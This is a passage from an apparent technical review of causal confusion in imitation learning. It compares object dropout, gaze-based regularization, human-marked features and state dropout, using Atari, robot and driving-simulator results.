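Park and colleagues note that OREO works only with images, so it can't help when the input is a list of readings such as MountainCar's position and velocity. They also note that it doesn't identify the causes of the expert's actions. A user gets a policy that may act better, but no mask or graph showing what the expert responded to. Park and colleagues regard attention to all objects as a reasonable substitute while the causal problem remains open. They also report that OREO had higher success rates than cloning in a driving simulator.

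Banayeeanzade and colleagues describe a later version of OREO by Zhang and Zheng, which works on bird's-eye views of a scene and masks objects in sequence. They also report that OREO performs better when combined with their own training method, which uses recordings of where people looked.

Better ways of dividing an image into objects have appeared since 2021. Many use slots, which *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes as separate latent states that an autoencoder extracts from a scene, each meant to represent one object. With slots, a learner could in principle hide one Pong paddle and keep the other, which is impossible when both share a code. *Causal-JEPA* (2026) applies object-level masking to world models, which predict how a scene will develop, rather than to imitation.

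*More Structure, Not More Capacity* (2026) offers some evidence that slots help imitation. In simulated robot tasks with new object and goal positions, policies that used slots outperformed policies that used dense image features by 22.4 percent under matched conditions. The test did not address nuisance inputs, so it is not evidence that slots cure causal confusion.

Other recent methods add information about which parts of an image matter. *What Matters, When?* (2026) credits two of them, ImitDiff and DRAIL, with making robot policies more robust through semantic guidance and representations of task-relevant regions. This addresses the main weakness of random dropping, which treats the scoreboard and the ball the same way.

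*Policy Contrastive Decoding for Robotic Foundation Models* (2025) uses such information after training. At each step, the method runs the policy on the camera image and on a copy with the target object removed. It then contrasts the two sets of action probabilities to shift the policy's focus towards the object. In the driving example, a policy that brakes just as readily with the pedestrian removed must be relying on something else, such as the brake light. Unlike OREO, which hides objects without knowing their role, this method needs to hide the cause, so a person first has to mark the target object with a point or a box in the opening image.

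## Using the expert's gaze to guide training

People usually look at the things they are responding to. A driver who brakes for a pedestrian has probably looked at the pedestrian and has little reason to look at the brake light. A record of where the driver looked is therefore evidence about which inputs caused the braking. An eye tracker can collect this record during the demonstration, so nobody has to question the driver.

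Banayeeanzade and colleagues' method, GABRIL (gaze-based regularization in imitation learning), uses the gaze record only during training. It adds a term to the cloning loss that trains the image encoder to be most active where the expert looked. The trained policy takes ordinary images as input and needs no eye tracker.

### From gaze points to a mask

The tracker gives one point (xᵢ, yᵢ) for each frame i. GABRIL turns the points from nearby frames into a blurred mask,

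ḡᵢ = Σⱼ α^|j| · N((xᵢ₊ⱼ, yᵢ₊ⱼ), γ²β^(−2|j|) I), with j running from −k to k,

and rescales it to lie between 0 and 1. Each term is a round Gaussian blob centered on a gaze point. For Atari, the researchers set α = 0.7, β = 0.99 and γ = 15. The blob for the current frame has a standard deviation of 15 pixels in an image of 84 by 84, and each step away in time multiplies a blob's weight by 0.7 and widens it by about 1 percent.

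Past frames stand in for the player's short-term memory. Future frames help because people often look at an object shortly before it matters. Future frames are available because training happens after the recording.

Adding up frames also gives brief glances little weight. Suppose a driver watches a pedestrian for ten frames, glances at the brake light for one, and then watches the pedestrian for ten more. The blob on the light is then less than a quarter as strong as the one on the pedestrian, even in the frame of the glance itself.

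### Matching the encoder to the mask

Let ψ be the image encoder and o an image. GABRIL computes a map φ(ψ(o)) of where the encoder is active. It takes the absolute values of the last convolutional layer's outputs, averages them over the channels at each position, applies a softmax over positions, and enlarges the result to the size of the image. The full loss is

L = L_BC + λ · (1/NM) Σᵢ ‖φ(ψ(oᵢ)) − gᵢ‖²,

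where L_BC is the cloning loss, gᵢ the rescaled mask, N the number of frames and M the number of pixels. The Atari experiments used λ = 10.

This controls where the encoder is most active, but only loosely constrains what the policy uses. Suppose the average activity is 10 where the player looked and 5 at the display of the previous action. After the softmax, the display's value on the map is under 1 percent of the value at the gaze point, although the policy still receives half as much activity from the display as from the gaze point. Features at the gaze point can also carry information about their surroundings, as they can in OREO.

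### What the robustness proposition assumes

Banayeeanzade and colleagues motivate the loss with a proposition. It states that the policy is robust, in the earlier sense that changing only the nuisance inputs leaves its actions unchanged, under two assumptions:

- The expert's gaze does not depend on the nuisance inputs. With causes s and nuisance inputs t, P(g | do(s, t)) = P(g | do(s, t′)) for any t and t′.
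- The gaze predictor φ reproduces the gaze mask exactly, g = φ(ψ(o)), and is invertible.

If φ is invertible, one can recover the encoding from the mask as φ⁻¹(g). The policy's action then depends only on the gaze, so the nuisance inputs, which do not affect the gaze, cannot affect the action.

The researchers acknowledge that neither assumption fully holds. An expert can be distracted by a nuisance input, and a useful encoding has to contain more than the gaze, so φ cannot be invertible in practice. For example, a driver may look at the same spot whether a traffic light is red or green, and a policy that depends only on the gaze mask would then do the same thing in both cases. The proposition explains where the idea for GABRIL came from, but the evidence that it works has to come from experiments.

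### Gaze-modulated dropout

An older method applies gaze to dropout. In *Gaze Training by Modulated Dropout Improves Imitation Learning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2019) vary the chance of dropping a feature with its distance from the gaze point. Their gaze-modulated dropout (GMD) works as follows:

1. Resize the gaze map to fit the feature map, and rescale it to run from 1 − p to 1. The result K gives the probability of keeping each position.
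2. Draw a random number between 0 and 1 for each position, and set all the features there to zero if the number is at least K.
3. When the policy runs, multiply the features by K instead of dropping any.

Chen and colleagues set p to 0.7. With this value, features at the gaze point always stay and features far from it stay 30 percent of the time.

Uniform dropout and OREO both hide causes as often as nuisance inputs, and in the earlier linear example this split the weight equally between the two. Unequal rates break the tie. If pₖ is the probability of dropping input k, the expected loss in that example becomes

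(1 − w₁ − w₂)² + w₁² p₁/(1 − p₁) + w₂² p₂/(1 − p₂).

If the expert looks near the cause, so that p₁ = 0.1 and p₂ = 0.7, the best weights are about 0.86 for the cause and 0.04 for the nuisance input, a ratio of 21 to 1. If the expert looks at the nuisance input instead, the ratio reverses.

Step 3 requires a gaze map while the policy is running. Chen and colleagues trained a second network on about 3,500 images to predict this map. In a driving simulator, on tracks not used in training, the policy with predicted gaze had a steering error 23.5 percent lower than one with uniform dropout. With other cars on the road, it drove 0.61 kilometers between infractions, compared with 0.40 for uniform dropout. It also predicted steering better than a policy whose "gaze" was a fixed blob in the center of the image, so the benefit came from more than a preference for the center. Chen and colleagues did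 not add a nuisance input to the test.

### Results on 15 Atari games

Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested GABRIL and other methods on the same 1,160 minutes of recorded play they had used to measure the display's effect on cloning, again with eight training runs per game. They told the players to look only at the screen and discarded episodes in which a player was distracted or played badly.

The first two columns below give the mean gain over a clone trained in the same condition. The last column, calculated from the published scores, gives the median drop in a method's own score from the original games to the confounded ones.

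| Method | Gain, original | Gain, confounded | Median fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral cloning | 0% | 0% | 26% |
| OREO | 13.0% | 11.3% | 34% |
| GMD | 9.6% | 17.9% | 22% |
| GABRIL | 13.0% | 27.1% | 18% |
| OREO with GABRIL | 21.9% | 29.3% | 17% |
| GMD with GABRIL | 22.7% | 32.7% | 21% |

OREO improved play by a similar amount with and without the display of the previous action, as it did in its developers' tests. GABRIL's gain doubled when the display was present, and the display worsened its play less than it worsened cloning's. We would expect this if gaze provides information about which inputs matter and OREO's random dropping does not.

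The protection is partial, though, since GABRIL with the display scored lower in 11 of the 15 games than an ordinary clone did without the display. The better gaze method also varied by game. In the confounded version of RoadRunner, GMD scored 15,600.0, while GABRIL scored 9,165.7, no better than cloning's 9,177.3. In Phoenix, GABRIL scored 2,006.9 and GMD only 992.4, well below cloning's 1,638.4.

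The set-up probably favored the use of gaze. The researchers appear to have drawn the previous action on the images after the recording, in which case the players could not have looked at it. The assumption that nuisance inputs don't affect gaze would then hold automatically for the drawn action, but it may fail for a real brake light or scoreboard, which can attract a glance.

Percentage gains are hard to compare across papers. Saran, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze*, reported that their gaze loss, CGL, improved cloning by an average of 95 percent over 20 Atari games. In the same experiments by Banayeeanzade and colleagues, CGL improved cloning by 1.4 percent on the original games and 0.8 percent on the confounded ones. The two studies used different recordings, and a weak clone leaves more room for a large percentage gain. CGL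 penalizes a network for ignoring places where the person looked, but not for being active elsewhere, so a policy can keep this loss low and still rely on the display.

### The 179 percent, and the test with less gaze data

The GABRIL abstract reports that the method's improvement over cloning on Atari is about 179 percent more than that of other methods. This figure compares gains rather than scores, so if another method raised the clone's score by 10 percent, a gain 179 percent larger would be about 28 percent.

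This figure doesn't obviously follow from the published averages, so the table is a better guide to the size of the effect. GABRIL gained an average of 20.1 percent over the two conditions, which is 46 percent more than GMD's 13.8 percent and 123 percent more than the 9.0 percent of GRIL, a method that trains one network to predict both the action and the gaze.

To find out how much gaze data the method needs, the researchers kept all the recorded actions in two games, Seaquest and DemonAttack, and applied the gaze loss to only some of the frames. They report that the policy still performed reasonably well with 20 percent of the gaze data. Play averaged 77 minutes per game, so this is about 15 minutes of eye tracking. That would let someone add a little gaze data to a large existing set of demonstrations. But it is uncertain how much gaze data other games would need, because GABRIL gained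 most over cloning in these two games in the original condition, and the plots show the standard deviations at a fifth of their real size.

### What a gaze point leaves out

People also use their peripheral vision. A Pong player can watch the ball while keeping track of the paddle. If the paddle is 60 pixels from the gaze point, GABRIL's blob for the current frame has fallen to about 0.03 percent of its peak at the paddle's position. The paddle stays in the mask only if the player looked near it a few frames earlier or later. The cloning loss can still preserve the paddle, because the gaze term is a penalty and does not delete anything, but a large λ would make that harder.

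Gaze also doesn't show which property of an object the expert is responding to. A driver who looks at the car ahead may be responding to its distance, its speed or its brake lights, while its color is irrelevant. All of these are in the same part of the image, so a gaze mask can't separate them.

Some causes of the driver's actions are not in the image, such as a siren, a spoken direction or a speed limit the driver remembers from a sign. GABRIL's loss acts only on image features, so if the policy receives the car's speed as a separate number, the loss neither protects nor suppresses that input.

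Banayeeanzade and colleagues also state that GABRIL is not designed for the copycat problem. Gaze helps little there, because the movement of the objects the player watches can reveal the player's previous action.

### Letting people mark or name what matters

An expert can also point out the relevant features deliberately. In *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025), a person teaching a robot arm can put small printed markers on relevant objects and name others aloud, for example by saying "look at the light on the coffee machine". The encoder learns to predict the markers' positions. A segmentation model finds the objects that the person marked or named, and the policy trains on images with everything else blacked out. A second encoder then learns to produce the same features from complete images, so the robot needs neither markers nor instructions when it works alone.

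Dai and colleagues measured how much teaching time this takes. Ten people each had five minutes to teach the robot to put a cup under a coffee machine, once with markers and speech and once without. Placing the markers took less than 15 seconds. People gave about 9 demonstrations with the extra inputs and 11 without. The researchers then trained each method on seven minutes of this data. The robot brought the cup to the machine in more than 77 percent of tests with CIVIL and about 40 percent with cloning.

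The explanation evidently helped more than the two lost demonstrations would have. Still, the test covered one task and nine arrangements of objects, and eight of the ten people had interacted with robots before. Dai and colleagues also note that some things are hard to put into words, such as visual cues that people use without being aware of them. Gaze may capture some of these.

Verbal instructions work better than gaze for identifying causes that have no location. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) pairs each demonstration with an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop". A language model turns the instruction into a mask that marks which of the 19 numbers describing the robot, the objects and the person nearby are relevant. Training then adds noise to the irrelevant numbers and penalizes any resulting change in the learned reward. This directly tests whether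 the reward depends on those numbers, whereas GABRIL only compares activity maps. The same penalty could be applied to the actions of a cloned policy. Hwang and colleagues report that their method needed up to 4.7 times less data than earlier methods that learn rewards from language.

Recording gaze takes no extra time per demonstration, but the equipment can take a lot of work to set up and use. For *GazeAct*, Pani, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had 20 people operate a robot through a screen with a built-in eye tracker. They calibrated the tracker for each person and day, synchronized it with the robot, and transferred each gaze point to the camera views that the operator was not watching. They collected 12,000 demonstrations of about 30 seconds each, or 100 hours in total. Training with this gaze data raised average success on 18 real tasks from 48.1 to 58.6 percent, and guiding the network's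 attention with real gaze worked better than using generic targets.

Other methods try to avoid human annotation. *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) trains on gaze that a separate network generates. *AutoFocus-IL* (Gong, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025), whose team includes all four GABRIL researchers, replaces gaze with the output of a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images. The model receives sampled frames and the expert's action, and selects the objects that matter for that action. Training then penalizes activity away from those objects. With 100 demonstrations per task, a robot arm trained this way succeeded in 28 of 40 trials, compared with 8 of 40 for cloning. Half of the trials had distracting objects in the background.

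| Method | What the expert or teacher adds | Reported effort |
|---|---|---|
| GABRIL | gaze | an eye tracker, with no extra time per demonstration |
| GazeAct | gaze, matched across cameras | an eye tracker, calibration for each person and day |
| CIVIL | markers and spoken names | under 15 seconds for markers, about two fewer demonstrations in five minutes |
| Masked IRL | one instruction per demonstration | a sentence each |
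| AutoFocus-IL | nothing | computation only |

The method in the last row takes the least human effort, but its evidence doesn't come from the person who gave the demonstration, as gaze and markers do. It relies on a vision-language model's general knowledge of what such a person would normally respond to. That should be enough to pick out a pedestrian over a brake light, but it may miss an unusual cue that this expert relied on. To save computation, AutoFocus-IL queries the model again only when the set of visible objects changes. Gong and colleagues point out that it can therefore miss a pedestrian who was already in view on the sidewalk and then steps into the road.

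## Evidence from driving and from larger policies

Experiments confirm that driving policies suffer from causal confusion, but evidence that a particular remedy works is harder to find. De Haan and colleagues did not test their mask search in driving. They cited other researchers' driving results only to show that the problem occurs in realistic settings.

### Better prediction, worse driving

The most telling of those results comes from Wang and colleagues (2019), who trained policies to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. The policies received overhead images, either with or without the car's own past positions. De Haan and colleagues reprint the figures:

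| | Perplexity | Distance | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 6.49 ± 5.72 |
| Without history | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 ± 0.78 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

Perplexity measures how badly a policy predicts held-out demonstrations, so lower is better. The policy with history predicted the expert better, but it drove only 54 percent as far as the policy without history and needed more than twice as many interventions. The collision counts vary too much to be strong evidence on their own. Both policies had the same architecture and trained on data in which the researchers deliberately perturbed the expert's driving. Such perturbations are a common precaution against covariate shift, but adding history still made the driving worse.

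A larger test gave a similar result. *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used nuPlan, a data set of 1,300 hours of real driving in four cities. Its planner receives a map, the traffic lights and the positions of other road users, and predicts the car's path for the next eight seconds. An open-loop score measures how well that path matches the recorded one. For the closed-loop scores, the planner drives a simulated car for 15 seconds while other cars either replay their recorded movements or react to the simulated car. All scores run from 0 to 100.

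| What the planner knows about its own car | Open loop | Closed loop, replayed traffic | Closed loop, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past motion | 90.28 | 61.02 | 59.85 |
| Position and heading only | 81.13 | 85.99 | 79.38 |
| The same, plus speed | 86.42 | 81.32 | 75.75 |
| The same, plus acceleration | 87.71 | 81.76 | 74.51 |
| The same, plus steering angle | 88.45 | 83.32 | 77.52 |

The planner with past motion scored 9 points higher in open loop than the one with only position and heading, but 25 points lower with replayed traffic. Adding the current speed also lowered the closed-loop score by about 4 points, but adding the steering angle recovered some of the loss.

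Cheng and colleagues also intervened on an input directly. In one left turn, they changed only the steering angle, from 0.15 to 0.5 radians, and the planned path left the road. The current steering angle limits where a car can go next, so it was reasonable for the path to change, but not for it to leave the road.

### Cars that stop and fail to restart

A clone that takes its car's speed as an input can develop a well-known failure called the inertia problem. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, found it in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. When the expert's car is stopped at a red light, it almost always stays still in the next frame too. A clone can therefore learn to associate low speed with not accelerating, so it stops too often and has trouble starting again.

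Suppose a driver waits at a light for 30 seconds while a log records ten frames per second. The speed is zero in all 300 frames, and the driver presses the accelerator only in the last one. The rule "if the speed is zero, stay still" matches the driver's action in 299 of them, but a car that follows it will never leave the light.

The inertia problem differs from the brake-light example because speed is a cause of the expert's actions. A driver who approaches a junction quickly has to brake earlier than one who approaches slowly. Codevilla and colleagues gave their policy the speed because it can't otherwise learn when to accelerate or brake to reach a desired speed. A mask that identifies the causes correctly would keep the speed, but the policy could still use it wrongly, so even a perfect mask search might not solve the inertia problem.

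The remedy was to train the image network to predict the car's speed as well as supply features for driving. A single image shows little about motion, so the network has to infer the speed from free space, curves and traffic lights, which also lead a driver to speed up or slow down. This training is meant to make the policy rely more on these cues and less on the speed reading.

*Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) gives an explanation close to that of Spencer and colleagues. Each variable a model observes about the car's own state, such as its speed or previous commands, increases the number of possible combinations of inputs, so the training data cover them more sparsely. The car is then more likely to encounter a combination that the data barely include.

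The driving method most similar in approach to the mask search is probably *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021). It encodes the observations as latent variables, selects the ones it identifies as causes, and trains the policy on those alone, which end up being only two. The paper warns against judging a remedy only by whether it reduces inertia, because a method that makes the car speed up may restart it at the light and then cause a collision.

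### Hiding the trail of past positions

*ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) describes an early remedy from the self-driving company Waymo. The network receives top-down drawings of the road, traffic lights, other road users and intended route. One drawing shows the car's own positions over the past few seconds as a trail of points.

The researchers worried that the network would extrapolate this trail instead of learning why the expert moved as it did. For example, it might learn to stop at a stop sign only if the trail shows the car already slowing down. Such a network would never stop when driving on its own, because nothing would make it begin to slow down.

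Half of the training examples kept only the current position from the trail, so the network had to predict the expert's path from the rest of the scene. This is the selective dropout discussed earlier, which hides only the suspect input.

The experiments don't measure how much the dropout helped, because all five versions of the model used it. All five handled stop signs and red lights well in simple tests. This is consistent with the dropout working, but a version without it might have done well too.

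Dropout was not enough by itself. With only dropout added to plain cloning, the car collided with a parked car in about half of 20 scenarios and sometimes got stuck behind it. When started off course on a curve, it recovered in none of 20 attempts. The final version was also trained on perturbed trajectories, with penalties for collisions and for leaving the road, and its training ignored the expert's path in a random half of the examples. It collided with the parked car in 10 percent of scenarios and recovered from every off-course start.

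Bansal and colleagues also tested which features the final model responded to. They ran 20 scenarios with and without the stop signs drawn, and another 20 with and without other vehicles. The model behaved correctly in all of them, which is good evidence that the signs and vehicles influenced its driving. A test that kept the scene fixed and changed only the trail would also have been useful.

The researchers removed long segments in which the car stood still from the training data, which may have helped with inertia. In the red-light example, keeping only the last three seconds of the wait would leave 30 frames, and the rule "stay still" would be wrong in one of 30 instead of one of 300. The same network should then be less likely to learn that rule.

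### State dropout on nuPlan

Cheng and colleagues applied the same idea to individual readings. Their state dropout encoder turns each reading of the car's state into a separate vector, and an attention layer combines the vectors into one. During training, the encoder drops each reading except position and heading with a set probability, which is 0.75 in the final planner. The planner receives all the readings when it drives.

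The three readings that can be dropped are speed, acceleration and steering angle. Training hides all three in 42 percent of examples and shows all three in only 1.6 percent. One million frames and 25 passes over the data still give the planner about 390,000 examples with all three readings, which is enough to learn from.

The table gives closed-loop scores. The hard scenarios are those on which a leading rule-based planner had done worst.

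| Planner | Random scenarios, replayed | Random scenarios, reactive | Hard scenarios, replayed | Hard scenarios, reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position and heading only | 85.99 | 79.38 | 68.44 | 63.14 |
| All readings | 83.19 | 74.79 | 67.57 | 58.99 |
| All readings, with state dropout | 86.48 | 80.59 | 72.68 | 61.70 |

State dropout improved all four scores, by 2.7 to 5.8 points. Some of this improvement may be noise. The paper reports two sets of scores for the planner with all readings and no dropout, and they differ by up to 3 points, presumably because they come from separate training runs. The two larger gains, of 5.1 and 5.8 points, are therefore more convincing than the other two.

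In closed loop, a planner given only position and heading, without the other readings, came within about a point of the one with state dropout on random scenarios and did slightly better on hard scenarios with reactive traffic. Dropout was clearly ahead only on hard scenarios with replayed traffic. In open loop, dropout scored 87.07 on random scenarios, compared with 81.13 for the planner without the readings. Cheng and colleagues point out that a planner that doesn't know its own speed faces a fundamentally ambiguous task.

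On random scenarios with replayed traffic, the planner's score rose with the dropout rate, from 81.70 at a rate of 0.25 to 83.71 at 0.5 and 86.48 at 0.75. The same comparison lists 77.28 for no dropout, but the main test gives 83.19, so it is unclear whether the lowest rate helped. The planned path was less sensitive to changes in the readings with dropout, so at least part of the gain probably comes from weaker reliance on them.

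Training on perturbed positions made an even larger difference to some planners. Cheng and colleagues added random noise to the car's state and redrew the scene around its new position. This raised the score of the planner with dropout from 77.28 to 86.48, and that of the planner with only position and heading from 71.86 to 85.99. The planner with past motion gained nothing from similar training. They suspect that it mainly fails by extrapolating from its own history, which examples of recovery don't correct. If so, dropout and perturbation address different faults, and a planner would need both.

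### Masking objects across several frames

Sequential masking imitation learning (SEMI) extends OREO's object dropout to sequences of images. Zhang and Zheng (2024) say in *Imitating with Sequential Masks* that they took the idea from Granger causality, a test of whether one variable's past helps predict another variable.

An earlier conference version describes the input as a sequence of bird's-eye drawings showing the car, the planned route and nearby vehicles. As in OREO, training randomly hides regions that share a code. SEMI derives the mask from the first image and applies it to the whole sequence. If the mask stays in the same place, a moving vehicle may drive out from behind it and reappear in later frames.

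For the demonstrations, a person drove in one CARLA town with a game controller for about four hours, producing roughly 100,000 images. People brake and steer much less often than they use the throttle, so the researchers discarded many ordinary frames to leave about one rare event for every three common ones. They then tested the policy in five towns, ending each run after 2,500 frames or at the first collision.

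SEMI had a 45 percent lower collision rate than methods without masking and went longest on average before a collision. But it drove more slowly than the other methods, which could explain some of the difference, and the researchers say it tended to brake aggressively. Each policy drove each route only once, so luck may also have affected the results.

The argument for random masking is that an expert considers many features, while only a few others reveal the expert's action, so hiding features at random should stop a policy from relying on those few. Dropout does dilute a nuisance input in the earlier linear example. With four causes that each predict the action perfectly, the nuisance input gets a fifth of the total weight instead of half. But causes in driving rarely duplicate one another. A red light explains some braking and a pedestrian explains some, whereas the car's past motion,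 a nuisance input, predicts both. Past motion is then the most reliable predictor, and random masking dilutes it much less.

### OREO and gaze in CARLA

*Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* tests OREO in CARLA with 150 demonstrations of daytime driving. Each task has 25 routes, and the figures are success rates in percent, averaged over four training runs.

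| Training method | Straight road | One turn | Navigation | Navigation with moving obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 75.0 ± 1.7 | 43.0 ± 9.1 | 16.9 ± 7.6 | 18.0 ± 4.5 |
| Dropout | 82.0 ± 8.3 | 59.0 ± 3.3 | 30.4 ± 10.7 | 26.0 ± 6.0 |
| DropBlock | 74.0 ± 3.5 | 53.0 ± 5.2 | 21.7 ± 9.2 | 19.0 ± 5.2 |
| OREO | 87.0 ± 4.4 | 70.0 ± 7.2 | 35.7 ± 10.2 | 30.0 ± 4.5 |

OREO beat plain cloning by 12 to 27 percentage points, but ordinary dropout achieved 58 to 72 percent of each gain. On three of the four tasks, OREO led dropout by only 4 to 5 points, or about one route in 25, which is within the spread of the results. The 11-point lead on the task with one turn is more substantial. Codevilla and colleagues also found ordinary dropout useful in their CARLA experiments, where a rate of 50 percent after the last convolutional layer was the only regularization that mattered much.

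The researchers added no nuisance input to these tasks and didn't check whether the clones relied on one. The test therefore shows that OREO improves driving from a small set of demonstrations, but not that it does so by reducing causal confusion. They also describe the images as real-world, although CARLA is a simulator.

GABRIL's driving test was aimed more directly at causal confusion. Bench2Drive, a CARLA benchmark, has 44 tasks, and Banayeeanzade and colleagues chose ten that seemed most likely to cause such confusion. They recorded 20 demonstrations with gaze data for each task, for a total of 200 demonstrations and only 71 minutes of driving.

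GABRIL improved on cloning's driving score by 8.2 percent on routes from the demonstrations and by 8.5 percent on unseen routes, which combined different weather and lighting conditions. The score covers route completion and collisions, among other things. The similar gains suggest that the benefit carries over to new conditions.

However, the researchers trained only one model per method. Codevilla and colleagues found that driving policies trained on the same demonstrations can perform quite differently depending on their initial weights and the order of the training examples. Starting from a network pretrained on ordinary photographs did not fully remove this variation. A gain of about 8 percent between two single models could therefore be partly luck.

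The next best method in this test was the contrastive approach of Biswas, Pardhi and colleagues (2024), in *Gaze Supervision for Mitigating Causal Confusion in Driving Agents*. They recorded drivers' gaze in a virtual-reality version of CARLA. Their method makes two copies of each image, one with the unimportant regions blurred and one with the important regions blurred. It then trains the encoder to represent the original image more like the first copy than the second. GABRIL trains much faster because it needs only one pass through the encoder.

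Banayeeanzade and colleagues left OREO out of the driving test because it trained too slowly, so there is no direct comparison between OREO and GABRIL in driving. The two methods' driving results from separate papers aren't comparable either, because the routes, demonstrations and scores all differ.

Chen and colleagues compared gaze-modulated dropout with uniform dropout in their own simulator. Gaze-modulated dropout improved the success rate for overtaking other cars by 31.5 percent. Because both policies used dropout, this comparison isolates the value of gaze better than a comparison with plain cloning would.

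### More data and larger networks

A larger network could reduce causal confusion by detecting hazards on the road more accurately. In the earlier driving example, predictions based on the brake light are wrong in 2 percent of recorded frames, and predictions based on an imperfect reading of the road are wrong in 3 percent. If a larger network cuts the second error rate to 1 percent, the road becomes the better predictor even on the recordings. More demonstrations could have the same effect by training the network to detect hazards better.

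More demonstrations of the same kind would not make the light itself a worse predictor, though. It would still be wrong in 2 percent of frames. Recording more frames per second would make it more accurate, because the frames in which the driver starts or stops braking would be a smaller share of the total.

Codevilla and colleagues found that larger networks generalized better in their reactions to traffic lights and moving objects. But with a data set of 100 hours of simulated driving, they found that additional demonstrations had diminishing returns and could even worsen performance in unseen environments. They explain that most driving consists of a few simple behaviors, so the variety in a data set grows more slowly than its size.

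The control tasks described earlier gave similarly mixed results, since more examples seemed to remove the problem on MountainCar but not on Walker2d.

Bansal and colleagues trained on about 26 million examples, equal to 60 days of continuous driving, and still found plain imitation inadequate. Poor vision can't be the main reason, because a separate perception system had already turned the sensor data into clean drawings. But the failures they describe, such as hitting a parked car, could have happened because the demonstrations lacked similar situations, rather than because of a nuisance input. The nuPlan results point more specifically to a nuisance input, since including past motion still lowered the planner's score by 25 points after training on a million frames of real driving.

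*Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision*, a 2025 paper on end-to-end driving, states that recent systems trained on large collections of expert driving do well in open-loop tests but often much worse when they control the car. It attributes this gap to causal confusion, made worse by noise in the expert's trajectories that nothing in the scene explains. The gap alone is weak evidence for that diagnosis, because ordinary compounding errors would also produce it.

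Evidence from larger robot data sets is also indirect. In the GazeAct experiments, training with gaze still helped a policy that had 100 hours of demonstrations, so gaze added something the policy had not learned from the demonstrations alone. Without gaze, the policy may have been relying on nuisance inputs, or it may just have been locating small objects poorly.

Average success can rise with scale for many reasons, so it doesn't measure how much a policy relies on nuisance inputs. A more informative experiment would train policies of several sizes on, say, 10, 100 and 1,000 hours of driving, each with and without the car's past motion as an input. If scale reduces causal confusion, the gap in closed-loop performance between the two versions should shrink as the data and networks grow. The added hours would also have to vary in content, with some including more of the rare moments when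 a car starts to brake or pulls away, because past motion predicts the wrong action then.
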